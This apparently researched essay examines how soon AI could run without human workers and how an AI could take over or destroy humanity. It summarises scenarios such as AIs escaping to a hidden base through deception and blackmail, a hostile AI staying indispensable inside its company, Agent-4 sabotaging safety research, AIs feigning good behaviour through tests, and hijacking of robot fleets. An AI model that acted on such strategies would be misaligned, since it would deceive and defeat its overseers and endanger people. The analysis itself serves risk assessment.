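Robots already help build robots. IFR has published photographs of robots from the Japanese company Yaskawa assembling other robots. Tesla and Figure AI plan to use robots on their own production lines, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025*. But a robot on a production line may do only a few of the jobs there.

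UBTech, one of the largest humanoid makers, shipped about a thousand humanoids in the first half of 2026 and has raised its target for the year to 5,000 Walker S industrial robots. Counterpoint Research reports that UBTech's customers are mostly makers of cars and electronics, so most of these machines work on products other than robots. Even if UBTech used all 5,000 to assemble more humanoids, it would still depend on people at the companies that make its gears, motors and chips.

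Agility Robotics' RoboFab, in the United States, gives an idea of how many people the final assembly of robots still requires. Denain and Rivière report that it makes between 150 and 500 humanoids a year and has a target of 10,000, with a planned staff of 500. At that target, it would make 20 robots a year for each employee. Productivity would be much higher, but output would still depend on human labour.

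A better measure of progress toward self-replication would be the total hours of human work needed to make each robot, from mining the raw materials to final assembly. A company could fully automate its assembly line and barely reduce that total if its suppliers still relied on people.

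## Could AI keep itself running without people?

AI could not keep itself running without people today. Probably tens of millions of workers mine the materials, make the chips, build the data centres and maintain the power lines that AI depends on. Step 4 of the argument is that machines could do all of this alone, and forecasters disagree by decades about when that could happen. This step matters most for extinction, because an AI that killed these workers before machines could replace them would soon stop running.

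### What self-sufficiency means

In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) proposed a milestone that she hoped would be harder to dispute than AGI. AI is self-sufficient if AI systems and their machines could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely after every human suddenly died. This depends on both what AI could do in principle and which machines are already in place. For example, if people still ran the power stations when a sudden plague killed everyone, AI capable of running them might not have time to build the robots it needed before the grid failed.

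Cotra describes tasks of increasing difficulty. The AI would first have to stay switched on by repairing and eventually replacing the power plants, cables and buildings around its chips. It would then have to make more copies of itself. Better software could fit more copies onto the same chips for a while. After that, machines would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build data centres and power plants. To keep growing, the AI would also have to replace materials that ran short, cope with its own pollution and prepare for rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms.

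An AI could survive the death of humanity without meeting Cotra's definition. A machine population might never grow, or might last 30 years and learn whatever else it needed in that time. Humanity would be extinct in either case, so AI could become dangerous somewhat before it met the definition.

### From electricity to ore

Electricity is AI's most urgent need, because chips stop working as soon as it fails. The International Energy Agency (IEA) counted 76 million energy jobs in 2024, but that total includes people who make vehicles and improve energy efficiency. The number who keep electricity flowing is much smaller. More than half of energy workers have applied technical jobs, such as electrician, pipefitter or power-line worker. The IEA considers AI poorly suited, for now, to replacing workers in construction, operations and maintenance. But more than half of the firms, unions and educators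 in its survey reported critical hiring problems, which gives employers a reason to buy robots that could do the work.

New chips are less urgent, since an AI could run for years on the ones it already had. The SEMI Foundation, the charitable arm of a chip industry association, expects the industry to need about 2.6 million workers by 2030. The chipmaker TSMC had 90,557 employees at the end of 2025, of whom 24,917 were technicians.

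Chip factories are already highly automated. They have used robots to move materials since the 1980s, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Smart Manufacturing Makes Gains in Chip Industry*. At TSMC, an automated system carries wafers around the factory, and AI helps decide which machine should process them next. Yet the company's workforce grew by 8% in 2025. The number of technicians rose by only 2%, while the number of professionals, such as engineers, rose by 10%. TSMC was expanding, so these figures don't measure automation directly, but they suggest that automated factories still need many people who understand the process.

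Chip factories also need people to maintain their equipment. *SEMI Releases White Paper on PM Automation* (Shim, April 2026) summarises the industry association's study of preventive maintenance, the inspection, replacement and calibration that keep machines from failing. Workers still do much of it by hand, and more than 97% of the packaging and delivery of components is not designed for robots. A factory that processes wafers automatically could therefore still stop when a worn part needs changing.

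Driverless trucks are spreading quickly in mining, but nearly all of the recent growth was in China. GlobalData's *Development of Autonomous Trucks in the Global Mining Sector, 2026* (2026) counts 5,684 haul trucks in surface mines that drive themselves or are equipped to. That is 48% more than the 3,832 counted a year earlier, according to GlobeNewswire's *Development of Autonomous Trucks in the Global Mining Sector 2025 Industry Research* (2025). Outside China, the number rose only from 1,742 to 1,841.

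According to Mining Technology's *Adoption of autonomous mining equipment rapidly growing at sites*, an estimated 4.2% of mine trucks, surface drills and loaders are autonomous or autonomous-ready. Some mines are much further along, although driverless trucks still need mechanics. The mining writer Charles Pitts reports that one Chinese coal mine runs 100 electric trucks that don't have cabs.

Many smaller industries connect these links. Globaia's *AI Chain*, an online map of AI's physical supply chain, has 109 stages. At 32 of them, a single company, country or site controls most of the world's supply. A self-sufficient AI would have to automate every stage it needed, so the stage that took longest to automate would determine when AI could keep itself running without people.

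### Forecasts

In their 2026 debate in the magazine *Asterisk*, Cotra and Lee gave very different forecasts. The table compares their forecasts with two forecasts of parity, a related milestone at which losing all the AI would reduce output more than losing all the people.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra | Self-sufficient AI | Possible within 5 years, more likely than not within 10 |
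| Cotra | Parity in producing AI | Median of mid-2032 |
| Redwood Research | Parity in producing AI and winning wars | Median of late 2034 |
| Lee | Self-sufficient AI | Less than 10% within 20 years, median of 50 years, 10–20% chance of never |

The parity forecasts come from *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a 2026 post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. Cotra explains in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, that removing all the people from any major industry today would stop production entirely. Combine harvesters, for instance, would sit idle in the fields. Cotra uses "adequacy" for the point at which machines could just barely produce something by themselves.

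AI can't reach parity before adequacy, because no loss is worse than a complete stop. Cotra's median date for parity therefore implies that barely self-sufficient AI will probably exist by mid-2032, well within her ten-year forecast.

Cotra expects AI to take over AI research first. The resulting systems could learn new skills from far less data, including how to operate robots, mine ore and make chips. Her forecast so depends heavily on the software loop described earlier. If limited computing power or poor research judgement held back that loop, self-sufficiency would probably come later too.

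Lee thinks physical technology almost always takes longer than people expect, a view he formed partly from reporting on sidewalk robots and driverless taxis. He estimates it would take 10 to 20 years to go from a prototype with all the abilities of a human worker to 100 million or a billion affordable, repairable robots, and he thinks nobody is close to having that prototype.

They also disagree about how quickly industry would use capable machines once they existed. Cotra doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption in the AI industry by more than about two years. But in chip-industry maintenance, Shim reports an average gap of more than eight years between recognising the importance of common standards and putting them into practice. Shim attributes the gap to incompatible equipment, data and packaging rather than to a lack of technology. High demand for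 chips could shorten it, and a robot with good enough hands could work on equipment designed for people. Still, the gap suggests that factories may not adopt robots as soon as the robots are good enough.

### Know-how that nobody wrote down

If everyone in the chip industry disappeared but left behind the machines and textbooks, Lee thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Thousands of people in Taiwan know things like which settings prevent a particular problem on a particular machine. This is tacit knowledge, which people gain through practice and seldom write down.

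Some of the industry's knowledge is written down. TSMC employees registered 656,387 trade secrets in an internal system between 2013 and 2025. Factories also keep records on their machines, and *Semiconductor Fabs III* explains how engineers use them to trace faults. For example, if a chip's transistors switch on at the wrong voltage, the cause is probably in the one or two machines that make a certain insulating layer, so engineers search those machines' sensor signals and maintenance histories. An AI could learn from the same records.

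But records don't capture everything a technician notices, and Semiconductor Engineering's *Advancing Autonomous Fabs* describes current maintenance as "experience-based". TSMC plans for employees to get 70% of their learning from experience, 20% from feedback and guidance, and 10% from formal teaching. Many companies use the same ratio as a rule of thumb, so it is only weak evidence that chipmaking in particular depends on experience.

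Cotra expects AI to acquire the missing knowledge in one of two ways. Companies could train it on experts' work because automating that work would be profitable. Or it could become so good at learning that it would read textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error.

Lee questions whether the profits would be large. Fully automating a chip factory would save the workers' salaries, but it might not produce chips any faster. Cotra answers that the main gain would come from building more factories, since AI companies already want more chips than TSMC can supply. Lee agrees that more factories would be profitable. But if the industry is short of experts whose knowledge is hard to pass on, automating routine tasks would not relieve that shortage.

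Trial and error would also be slow, because a batch of advanced chips takes months to make. An AI that needed a hundred successive rounds of experiments would take decades. Running many experiments in parallel would help, as would learning more from each one. Current AI isn't good at this kind of learning. The research agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested abandoned sensible ideas after small, badly designed experiments. Cotra's forecast assumes that AI will get much better at it.

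In Lee's thought experiment, the experts also vanish without warning. An AI that could choose when to act might keep them at work and learn from them, by watching through cameras and asking questions, until it no longer needed them. The need for tacit knowledge may therefore only delay the danger, and it would give a hostile AI a reason to seem cooperative in the meantime.

### Scattered jobs and worn-out robots

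Some jobs are hard to automate because they are rare, awkward and far apart. Lee mentions climbing telephone poles to replace cables and moving through crawl spaces to connect them. Robots might do 99% of the work at a mine in Chile, but a person would have to be there to do the rest.

Suppose 50 million people work at a million sites, with 50 at each. If machines take over 99% of the work, half a job is left at each site, but each site still needs at least one person, so at least a million people remain. If someone has to be there day and night, each site needs more than four people working 40-hour weeks. That is over four million people, or more than 8% of the original workforce, even though machines do 99% of the work.

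An AI with no people to look after could abandon many of these sites. It wouldn't need farms, shops or hospitals, and it could take scrap metal from empty cities instead of mining ore in remote places. But Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, pointed out that chips and energy depend on thousands of other products. Companies have less reason to automate an obscure supplier than a leading chip factory. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to fill such gaps, much as language models learned coding, conversation and essay writing at around the same time.

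The robots would need maintenance too. Lee imagines a humanoid that has to go back to the factory after a week because a motor in its elbow has worn out. If a fleet is no longer growing, its size is

number of robots = robots made each year × years each robot lasts.

The top of Epoch AI's ambitious range for the end of 2030 is ten million humanoids a year. That rate could sustain a fleet of 20 million if each robot lasted two years, or 100 million if each lasted ten, so doubling their lifespan would increase the fleet as much as doubling production. Fragile robots might still be enough for an AI that needed few of them. Lee accepts that an AI that needed only a thousand could get by even if they broke down every week.

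Lee sees robots' bodies as a bigger obstacle than Cotra does, and suspects that matching some human advantages, such as skin that heals, may require an entirely different technology. Cotra thinks AI might invent one. A superintelligent system could direct people and robots in biology laboratories to create tiny, partly biological machines that reproduce, which could make humanoid robots unnecessary. Cotra thinks a very low probability for this route is hard to justify, while Lee thinks it could take decades. The route is the most speculative part of Cotra's forecast because it depends on science that does not yet exist.

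### How many people would AI still need?

Full self-sufficiency would come late, and AI could become dangerous before then. Cotra therefore proposes tracking how many people an AI population still needs and how expert those people must be. She guesses that it needs tens of millions today, and Lee agrees. She wants researchers to record what people and machines do at every stage of the chain that keeps AI running, so that they can see how fast the number of people needed falls.

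If AI needs tens of millions of workers, society has a great deal of power over it. The workers could strike, and they would probably notice preparations for a catastrophe. They would also need food, medicine and housing, so an AI would have to preserve much of civilisation to keep them working.

Once a hostile AI needed only a few thousand people to keep it running, it would no longer have a practical reason to keep everyone else alive. It might be able to bribe, persuade or threaten enough people to help, since even ten thousand would be only about one person in 800,000. It could kill almost everyone, use the survivors while it built more robots, and then kill them too.

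The expertise an AI needs from people matters as much as the number of people it needs. If the AI already knew how to do every job, it could direct untrained people through cameras and earpieces and replace anyone who refused. If it needed several thousand particular chip engineers, it would have to find and control those people, and a small group could stop it by refusing to work.

Cotra thinks a few thousand people working alongside millions of robots might eventually be enough to keep AI running. Lee disagrees because the work involves so many scattered jobs. But he thinks AI could direct a society of human workers a decade or more before robots could replace them affordably. He estimates that such a society would need tens of millions of people, and he hopes they wouldn't put up with it.

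Lee and Cotra would also look for different warning signs. Lee expects specialised machines to automate 95% to 99% of many jobs while people do the rest, so he would watch for humanoids that can take over whole jobs. Large numbers of cheap, reliable humanoids would change his mind even if their hands worked poorly. This year's rise in humanoid shipments doesn't clearly meet that description, since most of the robots go to entertainment, research and data collection, according to Counterpoint. Cotra would treat any kind of machine that reduced the human work needed to produce AI as a warning sign.

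### Does dependence protect people?

Some critics think AI poses no existential risk because it depends on people. Economics from the Top Down's *No, AI Does Not Pose an Existential Risk to Humanity* (2023) argues that minds cannot exist without bodies, and that there is no evidence that anything but evolution can design a body that sustains itself. It concludes that the risk from AI without such a body is "precisely zero", because people can unplug a program that goes rogue.

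The argument is right that AI depends on people today, but the network of machines that Davidson and Hadshar describe could reproduce even if no single machine in it could sustain itself. An AI's dependence on people also doesn't prove that it wouldn't kill them, because it might not want to survive or might not understand what it depends on.

An AI indifferent to its own survival would have no reason to spare the people who keep it running, and one that wanted to survive could overestimate what its robots can do. Cotra expects a period when AI does most of the work and nobody is sure how easily the remaining people could be replaced. AI systems might misjudge this too. The models that Owen and Bye tested overstated what they had achieved in their own research. An AI that made this mistake about its robots would eventually shut down, but too late to save anyone.

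An AI that knew it depended on people might only have to wait, because companies would have commercial reasons to automate the jobs it still needed people to do. Cotra expects AI companies, chip factories and their suppliers to race to do so once the technology is ready. As a side effect, people would lose some of the protection they get from AI needing them.

AI's dependence on people offers even less protection against disempowerment. Cotra thinks AI could plausibly take over the world and keep control while people still did essential physical work. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* quotes Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, who argue that even gradual improvements in AI, with no coordinated attempt to seize power, pose a substantial risk of eventually disempowering humanity.

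Workers whom an AI depended on could resist it only if enough of them stopped work together and could bear the consequences. If hospitals, food deliveries and banks relied on the same power stations as the AI, a strike that shut those stations down would also endanger the strikers and their families.

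## Would an AI need robots to destroy humanity?

An AI would probably not need robots of its own to start destroying humanity. It could pay, deceive or threaten people into acting for it, or take over machines that others had built. Robots would matter more later, when the AI had to reach survivors, stay in control or keep its power stations running without workers. A shortage of capable robots may therefore protect people less than it seems to, though it could still delay the worst outcome.

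No existing AI could do any of this. The 2026 International AI Safety Report said today's systems can't cause humanity to lose control, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) grants that many proposed scenarios depend on capabilities nobody has demonstrated. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) finds two main routes to extinction in the literature, neither of which has to start with robots: accidents or misuse, and an AI with goals of its own.

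### People as an AI's hands

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 essay on the blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued that AI could be dangerous even without bodies. He sets aside why AI systems would attack people and considers only whether they could win. He compares the AI systems to a huge population of skilled people on another planet who want to bring down civilisation and can reach it only through the internet.

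Like Cappelen and colleagues, Karnofsky thinks human-level AI would be enough if there were enough copies of it, and he estimates how many there could be. He assumes that training the first such AI takes 10^30 calculations, and that one copy needs 10^14 calculations a second to do a person's intellectual work. The computing power used for training could then provide

10^30 ÷ 10^14 = 10^16 seconds of work,

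or about 300 million years. That is enough to run 300 million copies for a year, equal to about 6% of the world's working-age population.

The number of copies depends on how much more computation it takes to train the AI than to run each copy. If training took a thousandth as much computation and each copy needed as much as before, there would be only 300,000 copies, closer in size to a large company than to a rival civilisation. Karnofsky expects the number to grow quickly from any starting point, because the AIs could earn money to rent more chips and find ways to run more copies on each one.

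People could still switch off AIs that ran on other people's servers, so in Karnofsky's account the AIs first need a safe base. They could recruit allies through deception, blackmail or sincere promises of good treatment later. The allies could rent servers and buy property in their own names, so the base would look like an ordinary business. Or the AIs could exploit security flaws to make a company's servers seem to be doing normal work. From their base, they could make money, recruit more people and build up weapons until governments hesitated to attack them.

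Karnofsky expects the base to then build factories and military machines, or to help supply the world with robots that contain hidden back doors. He also mentions biological weapons, which would not require a robot army. Human helpers could therefore temporarily substitute for robots or, with some weapons, make robots unnecessary for the attack itself.

Karnofsky's argument depends largely on the assumption that AIs around the world, including those that people rely on for defence, would side with one another against humanity. If some AIs were loyal, or had different goals from the rest, they could expose the plot. Karnofsky replies that a balance of power between companies or countries doesn't help if all their AIs are on the same side, but a sceptic would dispute that they would be. The assumption is more plausible for copies of one model than for systems that rival companies trained separately.

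Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, doubts that escaping would be a good plan even for a hostile AI. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), he points out that the leading companies control most of the advanced chips, so an escaped AI would have little computing power and would fall behind the AIs still inside those companies. The more widely it spread, the more likely someone would be to notice. Lifland thinks a hostile AI would do better to stay, become indispensable, and gain influence first over the company and then over the government. This plan wouldn't require robots either, because an AI that executives and officials trust already has people to carry out its plans.

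Human helpers are also less dependable than machines, since they can confess, quarrel or change their minds. An AI could reduce this problem by telling each person very little. The Manhattan Project employed more than 100,000 people, most of whom didn't know they were helping to build an atomic bomb. But Soviet spies found out, so a project of that size may not stay secret from a capable opponent who is looking for it.

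Whether people could unplug a hostile AI depends partly on how soon they understood what was happening. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes four runs of an exercise by the research organisation RAND, in which participants acted as the US National Security Council during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. In the scenario, AI controlled robots, drones, and water and power systems. Many participants thought current capabilities would be insufficient to respond. They also favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI. The designers had decided in advance that the attack would succeed, so the exercise is evidence about how ready governments are, not about whether an AI could launch such an attack.

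### Yudkowsky and Soares

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone, because training an AI to behave well doesn't determine what it wants. They compare this to evolution, which favoured people who had many descendants but did not make people want as many as possible. A commenter on the blog Astral Codex Ten notes that very few men donate large amounts to sperm banks, although this would be an easy way to have more descendants.

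Yudkowsky and Soares say we can predict that a superintelligence would win, though nobody can predict how. In the same way, an amateur can expect to lose to a strong chess program without knowing which moves it will play. They don't think lacking a body would be a serious obstacle, since an AI on the internet could get money and find people to do things for it. Their book illustrates this with a story about an AI called Sable, which escapes from its developer, works through people and causes a pandemic. The survivors then willingly build robots to replace the many workers who are sick or dead.

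The chess comparison leaves out the starting position. A decent player can beat the best program if the program starts with few enough pieces, and an AI without factories or soldiers would start far behind humanity. Chess programs are also given all the rules, while an AI trying to invent a new weapon would have to discover how parts of the world work through experiments, which take time, equipment and labour. Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence would need far fewer experiments than people do. That may be true, but nobody knows how many fewer.

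Some historical evidence supports the view that a small force can defeat a large society. A few hundred Spanish soldiers set out to conquer the Aztec empire in 1519, and it fell within about two years. But the Spanish had many thousands of local allies, and smallpox killed a large part of the Aztec population. This suggests that better technology and planning can overcome a huge disadvantage in numbers if the smaller side finds allies.

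Clara Collier, who moderated Cotra and Lee's debate, objected in a review that the book's argument depends on a sudden leap in AI's abilities. If AI improved gradually, people could learn from the failures of weaker systems and use those systems to help control stronger ones. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that even if progress is gradual, people will at some point face the first AI able to kill them all, and methods that worked on weaker systems may then fail. This is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't justify the near-certainty of the book's title, because those methods might still work.

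### RAND's study of extinction

Claims about how an AI would defeat humanity are hard to check, partly because few people have worked them out in detail. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) notes that discussions of a sudden loss of control usually focus on preventing superintelligence or giving it acceptable goals, and less often on concrete scenarios.

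RAND took a more concrete approach in its May 2025 study *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Michael Vermeer, its lead author, explains the method in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. A scientist, an engineer and a mathematician started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove it. They had thought people were too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed for AI to wipe out. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try, and they didn't count the collapse of civilisation as extinction.

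The study examined three cases. For each one, the table gives the study's findings, as quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), and the main ways robots could matter.

| Case | RAND's finding | Where robots could enter |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | No plausible way for AI to cause extinction | Hardly at all, since an AI would act through computer systems or by deceiving officials |
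| Pathogens | Unclear whether extinction is likely, but impossible to rule out | In place of human helpers, and later to reach isolated survivors |
| Geoengineering (deliberately changing the climate) | A true extinction threat, though AI's role is unclear | In chemical production, if people would not do the work |

Nuclear weapons would probably not kill everyone, because people live in too many places. Nine countries have more than 12,000 warheads between them, but Vermeer writes that these couldn't hit everyone directly or contaminate all the world's farmland. A nuclear winter would probably leave survivors too.

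The pathogen case shows how much harder it is to kill everyone than to kill almost everyone. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer says a few thousand could eventually revive the species. Leaving only 4,000 people out of eight billion would require a death rate of 99.99995%. Vermeer thinks engineered diseases could probably kill nearly everyone who caught them. The main obstacle would be communities that isolated themselves.

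In the third case, ordinary carbon dioxide emissions would not make the whole planet uninhabitable, but Vermeer says enough of certain stronger greenhouse gases could. Producing that much would take an operation the size of a major industry, and it would have to escape international monitoring. The study called this case a "potential falsification" of its starting hypothesis, so it is poor support for the view that extinction is impossible, though it suggests that causing extinction would be extremely hard.

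RAND concluded that an AI would need four things to succeed:

1. The objective of causing human extinction.
2. Control of the key physical systems that create the threat.
3. The ability to persuade people to help and to hide its actions for long enough.
4. The ability to carry on without people.

Robots matter mainly for the second and fourth requirements. The Sociable reports that, in the study's pathogen case, an AI would need either human help or "generally capable robotics" to act in the physical world. Human help could be enough early on. But as people died, the power stations and data centres they ran would almost certainly stop, and the AI would still have to find the isolated survivors. It would then be difficult for the AI to manage without robots.

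The fourth requirement fits the climate case less well. The gases would last for hundreds or thousands of years, so they would keep heating the planet even if the AI stopped working. An AI that didn't care about its own survival might then need no robots, although survivors would have time to look for a remedy.

An AI might also meet the first requirement by adopting extinction as a step toward some other goal, for instance to prevent people from switching it off. RAND's three cases leave out a world in which AI-run industry, without any plan to kill people, takes so much land and energy that they can no longer survive. This would require an enormous number of machines, so robots would matter much more than in any of the three cases.

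The study is also limited because it mostly considered the threats one at a time. It acknowledged that an attacker might combine them, and that a small surviving population would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster. In either case, the first attack would need to kill fewer people for humanity to die out.

Vermeer opposes shutting down AI development and recommends reducing nuclear weapons, restricting dangerous greenhouse gases and improving pandemic surveillance. These measures would help whether an attacker used people or robots. Restricting robots would do much less against an AI that acted through people.

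### Loss of control first, extinction later

The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit organisation, replied to RAND the following month in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, arguing that an AI would not have to kill everyone in one campaign. In the Observatory's view, those who seize power seldom kill all their subjects, because they only need to show enough strength to make resistance seem pointless. Its example is the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which killed about 1,150 people, or roughly one in 8,000 inhabitants of the Netherlands, after which the country surrendered. Once an AI had control, it could cause extinction by any means and take as long as it liked.

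The Observatory also asks why a superintelligence would limit itself to the three threats RAND chose. That is a fair criticism of any general conclusion from the study, because three cases could disprove RAND's starting hypothesis but not prove it.

A commenter on the forum LessWrong objected that the reply changed the question. The commenter said that RAND had deliberately studied techniques for causing extinction, and that losing control of an AI would not make nuclear weapons any more capable of killing everyone. The response was that whoever controls a population can order one part of it to kill another, or have people make weapons under a pretext. Past genocides show that this doesn't require advanced technology.

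The Observatory is right that taking control is easier than killing everyone, and we can learn little from RAND's study about whether an AI could take control. But the Rotterdam example also shows how much physical force control requires. The German army had already invaded and was threatening to bomb other cities. Germany then occupied the country for five years with soldiers, police and the cooperation of Dutch officials. An AI would need human enforcers or robots to do the same.

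Human enforcers might not serve an AI forever. People often surrender because they expect to live, and they would have less reason to obey if they learned that their rulers planned to kill them all. Past genocides also left survivors. An AI that intended to kill everyone slowly would have to hide its plan for a very long time or have enforcers who would never refuse, which robots could be. Robots may therefore be more important for keeping control than for taking it.

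On the other hand, the occupation of the Netherlands ended because foreign armies defeated Germany. If an AI controlled the whole world, nobody outside its territory could come to the rescue.

### Smarter AI before abundant robots

If robots matter mainly in the later stages, the time people have between the arrival of dangerous software and the arrival of enough robots also matters. Davidson and Hadshar expect AI's intellectual abilities to start growing rapidly before physical production does, and to grow faster at first.

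They think intellectual work will be easier to automate because companies already have documents and other records of how people do it, while data on physical work is expensive to collect. AI research also involves a narrower range of tasks and avoids many practical problems of the physical world. Developers can run millions of copies of a new AI at once, whereas making millions of humanoid robots would take years.

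The technologies are also improving at different speeds. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the computing power a dollar buys doubles about every two years, and that AI algorithms double in efficiency every year or less. They guess that robot technology takes between one and four years to double in efficiency. Because the ranges overlap, these rates alone aren't enough to show that robots will lag. The time it takes to build factories is a stronger reason to expect a lag.

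Superintelligence will probably arrive before useful robots are widespread, but this is not certain. If AI research stalled just short of the level needed for an intelligence explosion, companies could spend a decade or more manufacturing useful robots before superintelligence arrived. Millions of robots might then already be at work when a dangerous AI appeared.

### The AI 2027 scenario

The best-known detailed story about this order of events is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Scott Alexander and Romeo Dean published in April 2025. It follows an imaginary American company, OpenBrain, to either a "slowdown" ending, in which people pause long enough to make the leading AI safer, or a "race" ending, in which they don't.

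| Date in the race ending | Event |
|---|---|
| Early 2026 | AI helps OpenBrain improve its algorithms 50% faster than it otherwise would |
| March 2027 | AI outperforms the best human programmers at AI research |
| September 2027 | 300,000 copies of an AI researcher, Agent-4, each think 50 times as fast as a person |
| December 2027 | Superintelligence |
| 2028 | Robots build more robots, and an industrial explosion begins |
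| 2030 | The AI kills almost everyone |

In the AI 2027 scenario, Agent-4 stays inside OpenBrain, where it sabotages some of the company's safety research and plans to give its successor goals that suit Agent-4. Governments later rely on AI for most important decisions, partly because each country fears falling behind its rival. The AI finally uses a biological weapon, not robots, to kill people, but robots allow it to survive afterwards.

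Lifland says people had already lost by the end of 2027, before the industrial explosion began. In the interview, Daniel Filan asked why a superintelligence would then wait two more years. Lifland answered that it loses little by waiting, since it has the situation under control and wants to be sure it can survive without people. He conceded that it is slightly odd for the AI to be very confident about controlling people but less confident about its own industry. He also said the team hadn't thought much about the exact timing.

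The robot build-up would be very fast. According to a set of user-made study notes, Knowt's *AI 2027*, output reaches a million units a month by mid-2028, including specialised factory equipment. Even if only a tenth of those were humanoids, factories would be making 1.2 million humanoids a year. Counterpoint expects companies to ship just over 50,000 humanoids in 2026, so output would have to grow almost fivefold a year for two years. That is about the fastest growth that Denain and Rivière inferred from wartime production, and they imagined the surge starting only at the end of 2027. Superintelligent planning might speed up construction, but it would have very little time to do so.

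The authors never presented 2027 as a firm prediction. Kokotajlo and Lifland explain that it was close to the team's single most likely year, while the members' median dates for AGI ranged from 2028 to 2035. They have revised their forecasts several times since:

- In January 2026, Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that they expected autonomous coding in the early 2030s and superintelligence in 2034. The new forecast gave no date for human extinction.
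- In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's own median for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. A company with this AI would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
- A later revision, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), moved the forecasts slightly earlier again.

Forecasts that move by a year or more within a few months can't support precise claims about when robots will become abundant. Some of the scenario's early steps may also be late. In the scenario, the algorithms of the leading company, OpenBrain, were improving 50% faster by early 2026, but Google DeepMind found no significant overall acceleration of its research as late as October. That finding covers only one company, though, and OpenBrain is supposed to be ahead of its rivals.

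Slower progress in AI software wouldn't necessarily give people a longer warning. If superintelligence arrived in 2034 instead of 2027, companies would have had seven more years to build robots for ordinary commercial reasons. The AI would then have less left to build before it could manage without people.

### Would people have warning?

Slow physical growth could give people time to react, since new mines and factories are hard to hide. Even if the number of robots doubled every year, it would take almost seven years to go from one million to 100 million, and longer on Lee's forecast. During that time, people could test the AI's goals, restrict its access to factories or stop building robots.

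But the growth of the robot industry would look much the same whether or not the AI behind it was hostile, so an inspector couldn't learn whom the robots would obey by counting factories. Governments might also respond to rapid growth abroad by building faster themselves. In Forethought's podcast episode *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and William MacAskill discuss the related question of whether an authoritarian country could lose the race to AGI but win the race to industrial dominance.

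Slow growth also suggests that a hostile AI would cooperate until robots were plentiful. Karnofsky compares this to a revolution, in which people avoid hopeless attacks on the government and then rise up together when they think they can win. If so, years of good behaviour would be weaker evidence of safety than they seem.

Suppose, as an invented example, that an AI has a 60% chance of being safe, a 20% chance of being hostile and patient, and a 20% chance of being hostile and impatient. A patient AI always behaves well for now, while an impatient one has a 50% chance of being caught. If nobody catches the AI doing anything wrong, the chance that it is safe rises to 67%. But the chance that it is hostile and patient also rises, to 22%, because the clean record makes only the impatient kind less likely.

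To wait patiently, however, an AI needs goals that extend years into the future, and it has to hide them through repeated tests. It also has to expect that waiting will improve its chances, which may be wrong because companies regularly replace their models. An AI that couldn't pass its goals on to its successor might lose everything by waiting. Lifland considers this perhaps the strongest reason for an AI to try to escape early.

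The two inferences therefore apply to different AIs. An AI that is secure in its position has reason to wait for robots, and watching factories being built would reveal little about its intentions. An AI that expects to be replaced has reason to act while it still depends on people. Its attempt would then be more likely to fail and alert everyone to the danger, but the failure would be a useful warning only if the AI had no other way to kill on a massive scale.

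## Could robots already in use be turned against people?

Attackers could turn some of today's robots against people, but not enough of them to threaten humanity. One security researcher has taken full control of a humanoid robot from nearby, and another found a flaw that may have exposed hundreds of thousands of robot vacuums at once. Nobody has shown they could seize a large number of robots strong and agile enough to do serious harm. Armed drones are more dangerous, and Ukraine alone makes millions of them a year.

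An AI that hijacked existing robots would gain physical reach, step 2 of the argument, without having to build any. It wouldn't achieve step 4, because the robots would still need people to repair them and make spare parts.

### How a fleet could change sides

In the RAND paper *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) raise the possibility that "millions of proliferated robots are a software update away" from acting for an adversary equipped with AI. The total reaches millions because they count self-driving cars, drones and household machines as robots. Michael Vermeer, the lead author, also led RAND's study of extinction.

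Robots of the same model usually run the same code, so they share the same security flaws. An attacker could reach them remotely through their network connections. The attacker might install malicious code, or might leave the code unchanged and give harmful instructions to the AI that controls the robot. Someone who controlled the manufacturer wouldn't need a security flaw, which helps explain why Vermeer and colleagues worry about Chinese companies becoming America's main robot suppliers.

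The harm a hijacked robot could do depends on its body. A hijacked vacuum cleaner can spy on a household, but a humanoid could open doors, carry things and use tools made for people. Vermeer and colleagues worry most about robots that move freely, handle objects well and have enough computing power on board to run AGI.

The attacker also has to direct many machines at once. A person can steer one robot at a time, whereas AGI might find the flaws, break into the machines and give each one its own task. Anthropic's Claude models have already found 11 of 21 known historical bugs in a codebase without hints, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026). Defenders can use the same ability to repair their software first.

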